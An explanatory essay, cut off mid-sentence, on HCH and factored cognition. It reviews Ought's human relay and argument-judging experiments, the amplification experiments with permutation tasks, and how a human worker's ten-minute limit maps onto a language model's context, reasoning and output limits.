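# Context-limited language-model instances as substitutes for time-limited human workers in HCH

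## HCH and the claim that short pieces of work can replace long thought

HCH is a thought experiment about how much a person could work out with unlimited help from copies of themselves. The person receives a question and may ask a machine further questions, which it answers exactly as the same person would if they had the same machine. Consulting the machine is therefore equivalent to consulting a copy, who can consult further copies, and so on down a branching tree. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post first published in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) called the person Hugh and offered the process as the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

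Christiano's definition does not specify how long Hugh may think. Much of the later interest comes from setting that time very low and asking whether enough copies of Hugh, each working for only minutes, can be arranged to achieve what one person does in months. Researchers tried this first with people and later with language models, where the worker at each point of the tree is a fresh run of the model that has only its training and the text it receives.

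Ought, a non-profit research organisation that did much of the early work, opens its project page, *Factored Cognition*, with an example from physics. In fifteen minutes at a computer, a person can look up facts, do sums and weigh a few considerations. Someone new to the field will not learn enough in that time to describe a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry. If that person can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies, each with fifteen minutes to work, the copies add up to 25 hours of work. If each copy also had 100 copies, the next layer would add up to 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year, though no one would have thought for more than fifteen minutes. The dispute is over whether work divided this way is worth nearly as much as the same number of hours of continuous thought.

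The tree also has to stop somewhere. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how it could, since if Hugh responds by asking the machine, his copy must also respond by asking the machine. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that if Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and no work gets done. Vaniver then described a better policy, in which Hugh answers a question if he can and otherwise splits it into smaller ones. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, this Hugh notices that lemmas A, B and C would settle it and sends each to a copy. The copy with lemma A may need three smaller lemmas and send those on in turn. Eventually a copy gets a lemma small enough to prove and writes down the proof, and the copies pass their results back up the tree.

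### Why the workers get only minutes

Nobody can build HCH itself, but one can try to imitate it. For any prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines a version in which P predicts what a human would say after consulting P's own predictions. Such an algorithm has to learn from examples of people at work, and the length of those examples matters a great deal. A commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, 2020), a report on an experiment with human workers, explained that it is easy to collect many samples of what a person does in ten minutes and very hard to collect many samples of what a person does in ten years. A decade of full-time work, roughly 20,000 hours, contains 120,000 ten-minute samples but only one ten-year sample.

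The commenter was thinking of iterated amplification, a training plan that starts with a model of the short-lived worker. Several copies of the model work together on questions too hard for one copy (amplification), and a new model is trained to reproduce the group's answers (distillation). The two steps then repeat with the new model as the worker. After many rounds, the result should approximate a tree of exponentially many copies, each doing a small part of the work.

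HCH is useful only if hard thinking can be divided into short pieces of work. Ought calls this approach factored cognition. Its later primer for people who program with language models, also titled *Factored Cognition*, defines the term as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The strongest form of the underlying capability claim is that *any* cognitive task can be divided recursively into self-contained parts that a person can do in about ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans more cautiously ask whether people can manage a complex cognitive task by repeatedly splitting it into "self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks", each easier than the original. They don't refer to every task or specify a time limit, and in a footnote they call even this version loose. They define a cognitive task as one whose goal is to provide information or answer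 a question, such as analysing a dataset or summarising a story.

The claim is demanding because it requires self-contained parts, which someone can do without knowing the broader task. If the task is a hard physics problem, the worker on one part has not seen the problem and need not even know that it concerns physics. Goldhaber and Evans point out that most collaboration is very different. A company that builds an electric car divides the work into engine, battery and steering, but everyone on the team knows about the car. The success of firms and research groups therefore supports only the weaker claim that people can divide up a task when they know what the whole task is.

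The capability claim doesn't address whether such a tree would stay aligned, meaning that it would keep serving what the person at the top wants. Christiano listed two hopes for the imitations of HCH, that they would be as capable as the algorithm they run on and that they would agree with the human's enlightened judgment. The capability claim concerns only the first. He was unsure whether to expect either, and he saw some tension between them, since a more guarded Hugh makes a less capable system. Capability still matters for alignment in practice because, as the commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's post observed, developers will have strong incentives to build other kinds of AI systems if divided work cannot keep up with them.

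The number of minutes varies by source. Goldhaber and Evans gave their workers ten, Ought's project page has fifteen, and the participants in some early online trials had 90 seconds per question, according to Ought's *Progress update* (2018). Rafael Harth, in another comment on Christiano's post, treated the time as a parameter t and took an hour as his example. The time limit matters mostly because of overhead. A worker has to take in the question and any notes that come with it, and has to write up the result for a stranger. Suppose that takes eight minutes. A ten-minute worker then has two minutes left for thinking and a one-hour worker has 52, so a turn six times as long gives 26 times as much thinking time. The claim is also weaker when workers have more time, and at ten years per worker it is close to a truism. A tree that works with ten-minute workers should also work with one-hour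 workers, but one that fails with ten-minute workers might still work with one-hour workers.

### Ought's mechanisms, from one answer to a tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* assembles the tree out of simpler procedures. H stands for a human worker who has fifteen minutes, x for the task, and n for the number of times the procedure may call on such a worker. The simplest procedure hands over the task and returns whatever comes back:

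f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves the problems that one person can solve in fifteen minutes and no others. The next procedure is iteration, in which workers take turns and leave notes. With three calls it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The formula is read from the inside out. The first worker receives the task and an empty starting point, and is told that two calls remain. The second receives the task and the first worker's partial answer. The third is told that no calls remain and has to finish. The total time now grows with n, but each worker can pass on what they understood only through notes that the next can read within fifteen minutes. Ought's Relay Game, an experiment with volunteer programmers, used this setup.

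Recursion lets each worker call on others while working:

f(x, n) = H(x, H<sub>limit n</sub>)

Those workers can call on others in turn, up to a total of n calls. If n is unlimited, the procedure is HCH. To enforce the limit, Ought attaches a call budget to each workspace, which is the question, notes, sub-questions and answers that a worker sees. A worker who asks a sub-question sets the maximum number of calls it may use, and any unused calls return to the worker's budget. In theory, sub-answers arrive instantly; otherwise, the whole tree would have to finish within the top worker's fifteen minutes. Real people cannot be paused while they wait for answers, so running the procedure with them requires workarounds.

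Ought's example is the product 351 × 5019.

| Worker | What the workspace contains | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Top | "What is 351 × 5019?" | Asks for 300 × 5019 and for 50 × 5019 |
| Second | "What is 300 × 5019?" | Replies 1505700 |
| Third | "What is 50 × 5019?" | Replies 250950 |
| Top, again | The question, both sub-questions and both answers | Asks for 1505700 + 250950 + 5019 |
| Fourth | "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?" | Replies 1761669 |
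| Top, again | All of the above | Replies 1761669 |

The second worker never sees the number 351. If 300 × 5019 is still too hard, that worker can ask someone for 3 × 5019 and append two zeros. Only the top worker deals with the whole problem, choosing the sub-questions (decomposition) and putting the answers together (recombination). This is easier here because people have known for centuries how to split a product.

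So far, every worker has to read everything in the question, which limits the size of the problems. Workers could not sort a list of a million elements this way, because the first worker could not read the list in fifteen minutes. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. The top worker writes the question as "What is [300] * [5019]?", and the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?". That worker can open a label to read the number, or pass it on unopened, for instance by asking another worker whether #1 equals 1. One label can stand for a whole book, and opening it shows the first sentence and a second label for the rest.

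Labels also make a worker's actions reusable. To find the length of list #1, a worker asks whether the list is empty. If it is, the answer is 0; otherwise, the worker asks for the rest of the list, asks for its length, and adds 1. No worker looks at an element, so the same steps work for every list. A system that stores workers' responses and replays them when the same workspace recurs (Ought calls this caching) would need a person for only these two cases.

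The taxonomy also includes more elaborate arrangements, in which workers can send follow-up messages to an earlier worker, edit a workspace that someone else left, or keep improving answers after the first reply. With a command called "reflect", a worker can get a pointer to the entire tree and have others check it for mistakes that no one could notice from their own part of it.

### Any program, in principle

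Ought argues that with pointers and either recursion or iteration, the mechanism is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that any computer can. One argument uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that stands at one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up the current symbol and its internal state in the table, then writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and changes state. Each worker can perform one step using the rule table, the current state, the current cell, and pointers to the cells on either side, which give access to the rest of the tape, however long it gets. Since some Turing machines can simulate all others, a chain of such workers can run any program. Ought's other argument is that its question-answering system closely resembles the programming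 language Scheme, for which a well-known textbook presents an interpreter written in Scheme itself, and that people could probably act out that interpreter easily.

Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, evaluated expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. He did this by asking and answering questions in Ought's software, following the rules of a machine that evaluates such expressions. Ought reported that after he had worked through two tiny expressions by hand, the software had stored every step that evaluation can require and could evaluate all further expressions unaided, including exponentiation and programs that loop forever.

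Complexity theory can measure how much the pointers add. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a collection of proofs, models the human as an algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of its input. Under this assumption, HCH without pointers reaches EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the input. Strong HCH, which has pointers, reaches R, the class of all problems that an algorithm can decide.

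### Why universality does not settle the claim

An appealing argument supports the capability claim but does not prove it. The argument is that if human thought is some kind of computation, then a tree of ten-minute workers can perform it.

The workers in the proof, however, only find a row in a table and copy out a symbol. A clerk who does this for a machine that proves theorems doesn't need to know what a theorem is, and a cheap circuit would do the job better. In Elkins's demonstration, the human had nothing left to contribute once Elkins had worked through two examples. All the insight is in the program on the tape, and the argument depends on somebody having put it there. Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on this point in a critique published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagined copies of an agent that run for at most one day in total, start out knowing concrete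 arithmetic, and are bright enough to understand algebra by evening. He asked how a system of such agents gets past its bottleneck "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI", that is, without a finished artificial general intelligence to simulate.

The number of steps is another problem. A program that a laptop finishes in a second runs through about a billion elementary operations, and a chain of workers who take one minute over each would need about 1,900 years. Trees can be far worse than chains. Suppose a worker must report the contents of cell i of a tape after step t. These depend only on cells i − 1, i and i + 1 after step t − 1, so the worker can ask three short questions and apply one rule, and no one needs to see the whole tape. But each step back in time triples the number of calls, so twenty steps of the machine take 5,230,176,601 calls, although they involve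 only 441 different questions. Caching removes the repeated work in this case because the same questions recur word for word, which seldom happens with questions in ordinary language.

With no limit on calls, the workers would not even need someone to supply the program. To prove a theorem, they could go through all strings of symbols in order of length and check whether each is a valid proof, a job that splits into trivial steps. With fifty symbols, proofs of a thousand characters give about 10<sup>1699</sup> candidates. The unlimited version of the claim is therefore true for questions whose answers people can check mechanically, but only exhaustive search is needed to make it true, so we learn nothing about thinking from this. The method fails for questions with no mechanical check, such as Ought's example of how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good.

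Ought hoped for a guarantee that any task, at any achievable quality, needs only a finite amount of computation. A finite amount can still be very large, so a more useful claim has to include an estimate of the amount. One exchange under Christiano's post indicates how large it might be. A commenter, cousin_it, asked for the hardest problem that HCH could solve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thought each. Christiano guessed that it was roughly going from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 people and three million years of work. Even so, cousin_it doubted the guess, since one day is not enough to get fluent in calculus. The thread ends with cousin_it asking Christiano to describe a typical day for someone inside the tree.

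Defenders of factored cognition can fairly reply that iterated amplification never runs the exponentially large tree. Each round uses a handful of copies, and training compresses their joint work into a single model before the next round begins. If that compression works, the size of the tree is no objection. However, this does not explain where the decompositions come from. The workers would have to find them in minutes, from the little that each can see. They can ask for help with that too. In one of Ought's examples, about how many dimes would fill a bathtub, a worker first asks for different ways to approach the task, receives a pointer to a list of five, and then asks for each to be applied. But choosing an approach to a hard problem may require long familiarity with it. Ought concedes a similar circularity in the case of reflection, where a system might already need to be good at divided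 reasoning before it could diagnose its own failures at it.

The claim still to be tested is that workers with little time and a narrow view can find good decompositions themselves and use them to solve hard problems on an affordable call budget. This claim is stronger and less certain than universality. An experiment tests the whole claim only if the workers choose the sub-questions. If a researcher writes the decomposition in advance, as one could for long multiplication, success shows that the pieces were small enough for the workers, but the researcher has done the hardest thinking outside the tree.

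## What trials with ten-minute human workers found

The first proposal for testing the capability claim on people was relay programming, a game described in 2017 by Buck Shlegeris, who had been reading Christiano's essays on amplification. A game master emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to reply with the email that the second player should receive. Each new player does the same for the next until someone solves the problem. Shlegeris's sample problem was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes, counting the original. He didn't know how to solve it and expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but he was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours.

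He imagined the players keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. If the first player thought of three approaches, that player would add a task to investigate each one, then a task to read the three summaries and pursue the most promising approach. He did not know how much this would slow people down, and he expected it to vary with the task. He guessed that front-end programming would take less than twice as long as usual, because it often consists of small steps in an obvious order. He doubted that he could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute pieces without translation tools, however many copies of himself took part. He admitted that the example was unfair, since the translation would take him a long time even without the time limit.

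### The Relay Game

Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, with Goldhaber in charge. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. For 5, there are six ways. A solution needs a mathematical idea and working code, and the website checks the answer automatically. The players shared a Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The first player saw only the problem, and after ten minutes the next player took over the document and the code. The game limited only the players' time. Unlike the workers in HCH, every player could see the whole problem and all the notes and code that earlier players had left.

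Goldhaber and Evans reported that 103 programmers volunteered and started 40 problems, of which 25 had chains of more than five people. The volunteers put in 48 hours of work and solved four problems. Ought's interim count (2018) was 98 sign-ups, about 47 hours of work and 281 turns.

By Goldhaber and Evans's estimate, one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours of solo work would have finished 32 problems. That comparison is too harsh on the relay, though. The 281 turns come to about seven per problem, or 70 minutes, so many relays stopped before they had used as much time as a lone player might need. A few individual problems are more informative:

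| Problem | Turns | Time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 130 minutes | Unsolved; the answer was off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 410 minutes | Unsolved because of a bug |

The last of these was the longest chain in the game. The puzzle asks how many integers below 10<sup>40</sup> contain all ten digits and have neighbouring digits that always differ by one. A program for this has to track which digits a number has already used, but one line of the players' code wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The line was still there when the 41st player finished. Someone who had written the whole program would have had some idea where to look, but a relay player had only ten minutes to understand the puzzle, the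 method and the code and then find the error. Adding more players does not help if the smallest useful piece of work takes longer than one turn.

In a few other turns, the player needed all ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried, with no clear next step. Long chains can make this worse, because each player may add to what the next one has to read. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, the document became so messy that some players spent their turns tidying it and writing out next steps.

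The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. One problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. That makes it a self-contained part in the sense of the capability claim. Debugging was different because finding a mistake often required knowing both the problem and the code. Players also developed conventions for their notes, such as using square brackets and strikethrough to mark what the next person should read or skip. Ought found it helpful when players wrote tests for parts of the program and kept task lists that separated tasks ready for work from those still too vague.

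These habits took practice. Ought noticed that a good player had to focus on improving the next player's position instead of making as much progress as possible, and that people usually needed several turns to get a feel for this. Most volunteers worked on only a few problems. Volunteers also varied in skill, and some could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so a relay might have failed for reasons unrelated to dividing the work.

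Because they had estimated the solo times and had not run a controlled comparison, Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" at Project Euler problems than the usual way of working. They also pointed out that relay players work in sequence, so the results would matter less if factored cognition turned out to depend on trees of workers who each see only their own part.

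When a reader later asked what the game had shown about the larger question, Goldhaber replied that it had not been particularly informative. The groups had found the problems hard, and he could not tell whether to blame the choice of problems, the teams or the software. He did gain a better sense of how to design such work. He suggested that software should let players hide whatever the next person does not need, and that players should decide what a task has to return before splitting it off. Both suggestions would bring a relay closer to HCH, where a worker gets a narrow question and returns an answer.

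### From limits on time to limits on text

Ought's other early tool, Mosaic, is a web app designed for trees, in which people split questions into sub-questions and use pointers to pass data along. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built the first version, but by July 2018 it had been tested only in informal trials with a single user (Ought 2018). One person who does every part of a tree remembers the other parts, so such trials cannot show how much harder the work becomes when workers are isolated from each other.

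Trials with several people followed at the end of the year. In seven weekly one-hour sessions, seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations worked together in Mosaic, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Every session but the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but thought it likely that the trials had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

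The 90-second limit in these sessions made people frantic, which may have made the task needlessly hard. Afterwards, Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters. A worker under that limit can think for longer but still cannot take in the whole task. The sessions also led Ought to add "oracles", people with full background information and no budget limit, who answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative to divide. Oracles save a lot of labour, but a tree that uses them shows only that division works for the remaining questions.

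In March 2019 Ought stopped asking workers to produce answers and had them judge other people's answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch, including that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree. In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album but could read at most 650 characters of the review, which was never all of it. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to pass off a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and for each question a new judge had to decide between the experts' two replies in the same way. The experts were not allowed to misquote the review.

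Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Trees still grew too large, and one ran for over two months, with 195 assignments for 22 people, without reaching an answer. Ought had also expected participants to discover good ways of choosing questions as they played to win. They did find tactics, but many suited only the rules of the game and the music reviews. Ought came to think that a few people needed to work on finding strategies in a concentrated way rather than intermittently.

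This counts against the capability claim, because it suggests that working out how to divide a task may need long, continuous thought. A defender could answer that somebody has to do this thinking only once, just as children can now follow long multiplication without the insight it took to invent it. This answer works if a strategy carries over to new kinds of questions. Ought was looking for such a strategy and had not found one.

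### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's next experiment used much smaller trees and a fixed structure. Evans (2020) introduced it in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* as part of a study of when a group can do complex cognitive work even though each person has "only minimal context". The full account, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), deals with short arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews.

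An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, true or false, using smaller claims and quotes from the review. A second expert chose quotes that undermined each step. The judges never saw the full review. One judge might see a smaller claim with the quotes for and against it, while another saw the main claim and had to say how likely it was if all the smaller claims were true. At least four people judged each step.

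Ought combined the judgements by a weakest-link rule, which accepts the main claim only if every step passes. A step passes if a chosen percentile of its judgements exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the threshold must be below that for the step to pass. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, some on the claim alone (depth 0), some on the claim with quotes (depth 1), and the rest on arguments with smaller claims between the main claim and the quotes (depth 2). The depth-2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average.

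| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The first two rows add up to 51 reviews and the last to 49, the number with enough judgements on every step.)

These figures are inflated because Ought chose the settings for each row after seeing the data, picking those that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true. This fitting alone produced a good result in the top row, where judges saw only the claim. Their median estimate of the chance that a claim was true was 50% for true and false claims alike, yet the fitted settings accepted no false claims. The settings for the bottom row were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so a single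 very sceptical judge could usually get an argument rejected. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy on the same arguments falls to 55%.

The judges could distinguish arguments for true claims from arguments for false ones somewhat. When each step is scored by the 25th percentile of its judges' ratings, nine of the arguments for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. But judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also found no clear difference between depth 1 and depth 2, even though some depth-2 judges had the advantage of seeing up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges saw 400. This comparison matters most here because it tests whether dividing an argument further helps people with little context judge it.

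Ought counted nine false claims that the judges accepted, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The smaller claims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap, because the rules allowed only quotes and no quote could show that evidence was missing.

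In other cases the missing context was spread over the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotes in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college, but they were hard to condense into a short quote. True claims ran into the same difficulty. Of the twelve that the judges rejected, six rested on ambiguous or indirect evidence, such as a paragraph that conveys that a film is good although no single sentence in it does. Ought thought that larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words might help, but had not tried either. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments also contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims.

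Those experts were Ought employees who had read the entire review and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. The experiment therefore tested whether people with a narrow view can check a decomposition, not whether they could find one. The participants' view was not always narrow, because the pool was small and many of them judged several steps of the same argument. Ought tried to avoid this and discarded judgements when participants said that what they had already seen had affected them.

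Ought hoped to move on to deeper trees and eventually to claims about whole collections of books. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI alignment, later commented under Evans's post that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no further updates. The next releases on Ought's project page, from September 2022, are a programming library and a tutorial for dividing work among calls to a language model.

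## Which limits on a model call correspond to a worker's ten minutes

A ten-minute limit would hardly restrict a language model, which can read a whole book while a person reads a page or two. An experimenter who replaces the people in the tree with model calls therefore has to limit something other than time. For a person, ten minutes limits reading, thinking, writing and learning about the task all at once. A model call has a separate setting for each of these, so it is easy to restrict one and leave the others unrestricted.

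### One clock, four limits

A context limit, which caps how much text an instance may see, corresponds to limited reading time. Ought had moved towards such a limit for people when it let judges read only a few hundred characters. In its taxonomy, Ought also wanted the visible part of every workspace to have a fixed, finite size, because the worker then follows a finite policy. In principle, one could write this policy as a table of every possible workspace and what the worker does with it.

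A step limit corresponds to limited thinking time. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. A step limit caps its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The match is cruder than for reading, because the network does some of its work before it writes anything, and a large network does more work per token than a small one.

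The answer needs its own length limit. People write short reports in ten minutes because typing is slow and takes time away from thinking. In a tree, answer length also matters because another worker has to read each answer. If a worker can read 1,300 tokens and the question and instructions take up 300, there is room for ten sub-answers of 100 tokens each. A worker who needs twenty has to ask for shorter ones or have another worker combine them first.

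The last restriction, on what a worker can learn about the task, corresponds to discarding an instance's memory after each run. People remember their earlier turns, so Ought had to throw out some judgements from participants who had seen other steps of the same argument. An experimenter can enforce with models a restriction that Ought could only approximate with people. However, an instance never gets better with practice. Relay players needed several turns to learn how to write useful notes, whereas an instance must either know how already or be told in its instructions, which uses up part of the context limit.

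Using models also removes a difficulty that Ought had with workers who wait for answers. Ought considered three workarounds. The organisers could stop the clock, which gives the worker extra time to think. They could hand the workspace to a new person, who has only the first person's notes. Or they could make the worker write a small program in advance to combine the answers. Ought preferred the handover. A model instance does no thinking while it waits, and the experimenter can restore its state by supplying the same text again. The experimenter can also restart it from the same point many times with different follow-up questions, which Ought said is impossible with people.

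None of the four limits restricts the knowledge a model stores in its weights during training. A context limit removes text from the prompt, a step limit shortens the reasoning, an output cap shortens the answer, and discarding memory deletes earlier runs. In Ought's physics example, fifteen minutes was too short for a newcomer to learn about broken supersymmetry. A model that learned about it in training doesn't need to read about it, however small its prompt. Human workers also bring their education, but one person's education covers few fields in depth. Whether this difference spoils the test is a separate question.

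| What ten minutes restricts | Corresponding limit | What the limit leaves unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Context limit | Long reasoning about a short text |
| Thinking | Step limit | Work the network does without writing anything |
| Writing | Output cap | Long reading and reasoning before a short answer |
| Learning about the task | Discarded memory | Whatever the notes carry over |

### From minutes to tokens

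Converting a worker's minutes into a model's tokens requires some rough assumptions. Suppose that a person reads 240 words a minute, thinks in words at about the pace of speech, 150 a minute, and types 40 words a minute, and that three English words make four tokens. Four minutes of reading then cover 960 words, or about 1,300 tokens. Six minutes of verbal thought produce 900 words, or 1,200 tokens.

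That uses up all ten minutes and leaves no time to write anything down. If R, T and W are the numbers of tokens that a worker reads, thinks and writes, a ten-minute turn has to satisfy

R/320 + T/200 + W/53 ≤ 10

A person takes almost two minutes to type a 100-token answer, time in which they could have produced nearly 400 tokens of thought. Separate caps do not reproduce this trade-off. An instance with caps of 1,300, 1,200 and 100 tokens can use all three in full, which would take a person about twelve minutes. If its question is short, it cannot use the leftover reading allowance for thinking. For a closer match, an experimenter could count reading, thinking and typing against a single time limit at these rates.

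The same rates show how far models have moved from a ten-minute worker:

| Tokens | Example | Time for a person to read | Time for a person to think in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Context window of GPT-3 (2020) | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 8,192 | Context window of the first GPT-4 (2023) | 26 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 100,000 | A very long chain of thought | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | Context window of several current models | 52 hours | 83 hours |

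A context window is the most text that a model can handle in one run, including what it writes. GPT-3's window imposed something close to a ten-minute limit, so nobody had to add one. A million-token window is more than 700 times what a person reads in four minutes. Both comparisons would hold even if the assumed rates were wrong by a factor of two or three.

Word counts are least reliable as a measure of thinking. People don't use words to recognise a face or see that a sofa will not fit through a door, so a word count misses much of the thinking done in six minutes. Ought's character limits also show that a limit on text can restrict a worker very differently from a limit on time. At six characters a word, counting the space, 650 characters are about 108 words, which take less than half a minute to read.

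### Calls that keep to one limit and break another

A model might reason for 100,000 tokens, hidden from the user, before answering a fifty-word question in one sentence. By the conversion above, that is eight hours of continuous verbal thought, which should be unnecessary if the capability claim is true. A step limit rules this out only if it counts hidden reasoning. A context limit can also rule it out, because the model rereads its chain of thought as it adds to it, but an experimenter who measures only the prompt will miss this use of context.

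A model can keep to a very strict step limit and output cap and still read far more than a person could in ten minutes. For example, it might receive a 100,000-word novel, which would take a person seven hours to read, and have to say at once, in one word, whether the narrator is lying. The answer's length doesn't indicate how much the model read, and because the model saw the whole book, the call is no evidence about people who see only parts of it.

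Search tools are harder to classify. Ought's workers had a computer, and its taxonomy allows queries to Google or Wikipedia as long as the information changes slowly compared with the time it takes to solve the problem. Whether a search fits within ten minutes depends on how much text it returns. Twenty search results of fifty words each take about four minutes to read, but twenty full pages of a thousand words each take almost an hour and a half. A cap on window size doesn't limit total reading if the software deletes each page before fetching the next, so the context limit has to cover everything the instance reads from start to finish. If the tool passes the query to another model, the call is delegation and belongs in the call budget.

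Ought warned that workers could interfere with each other if they shared a computer that keeps its state for longer than one turn. Such a computer also lets workers communicate. Likewise, a model instance that can open a file left by an earlier instance has a memory, even though it started with a fresh context.

An instance that receives a summary from its predecessor is in the same position as a player in the Relay Game. The arrangement legitimately counts as a series of short-lived workers if the summary fits within the reading allowance and the predecessor worked under the same limits. If the predecessor read everything and thought for hours, the long thinking still happened, just one step earlier. Some current systems summarize a long session when the context window fills up and continue from the summary. With a million-token window, each stage can take in more than a person reads in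 a working week, so these systems are relays of long-lived workers. The same is true of many systems that send parts of a job to fresh contexts.

### A narrow worker with a large document

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose a design for iterated amplification in which the human expert, H, looks at small parts of a large context as needed. For example, H might be asked what the largest risks are in a design described in a hundred-page document. At 400 words a page, the document would take a person nearly three hours to read. They hope H can divide the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the document, until each piece depends only on isolated facts.

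Whether this works depends on how the facts are connected. Page 12 of the document might specify a voltage that a component on page 80 cannot withstand. Neither page looks risky alone, so somebody has to ask a question that covers both, such as whether every component can withstand the voltage it will receive. A worker can ask that without reading either page, but only if they know to look for this kind of conflict.

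The experiments used contexts without any such surprises. In one of the five tasks, the context is a random permutation σ of 64 elements, which is a table that assigns each element to another (or to itself) so that every element appears exactly once as a result. The question is where an element x ends up after k applications of the table, with k below 64. The decomposition halves k. To find σ<sup>13</sup>(x), the worker does the following:

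1. Ask for σ<sup>6</sup>(x), and call the answer y.
2. Ask for σ<sup>6</sup>(y), and call the answer z.
3. Look up σ(z) in the table, and return it.

The worker sees a few labels but never the whole table. Step 3 is what Christiano and colleagues call a primitive question, which the system answers correctly and immediately from the context. The worker's side of the system gets information about the table only through primitive questions. Because the tables are random, knowledge in the weights cannot supply their contents.

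X, the model that answered the worker's sub-questions, encoded the entire context before answering anything. H′, which learned to imitate the worker, received only sequences of questions and answers. The context limit therefore applied to the coordinator, H′, and not to the copies of X. Because X could encode a context once and reuse the result for many questions, training was about ten times as fast.

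At the start of training, X answered at random, so the only reliable answers came from primitive questions. Trained to reproduce the combined answers, X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. The system needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations per task of how to divide a question, while direct training took tens of millions of examples.

The result shows that a coordinator with a very narrow view can guide a model to competence on the whole context, but not that a tree of narrow workers does the job well. Christiano and colleagues note that running their decompositions directly, as a recursive procedure, would be inefficient for every task. After training, X answered in one go and could treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage because dividing an interesting problem "can be much less efficient than considering the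 problem holistically".

H was also a hand-written algorithm instead of a person, so the researchers supplied the decompositions themselves. They state that the experiments do not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. The designers chose to give the worker a narrow view, and the contexts were small by human standards. The permutation takes up 256 tokens, and the largest input the system accepted was 1,024 tokens, fewer than the 1,300 a person can read in four minutes.

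### Matching workers by what they can finish

The limits so far restrict what goes into a worker's turn. One can also match workers by what comes out, by asking whether a model completes the tasks that a person completes in ten minutes. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In symbols, METR fits a curve of the form

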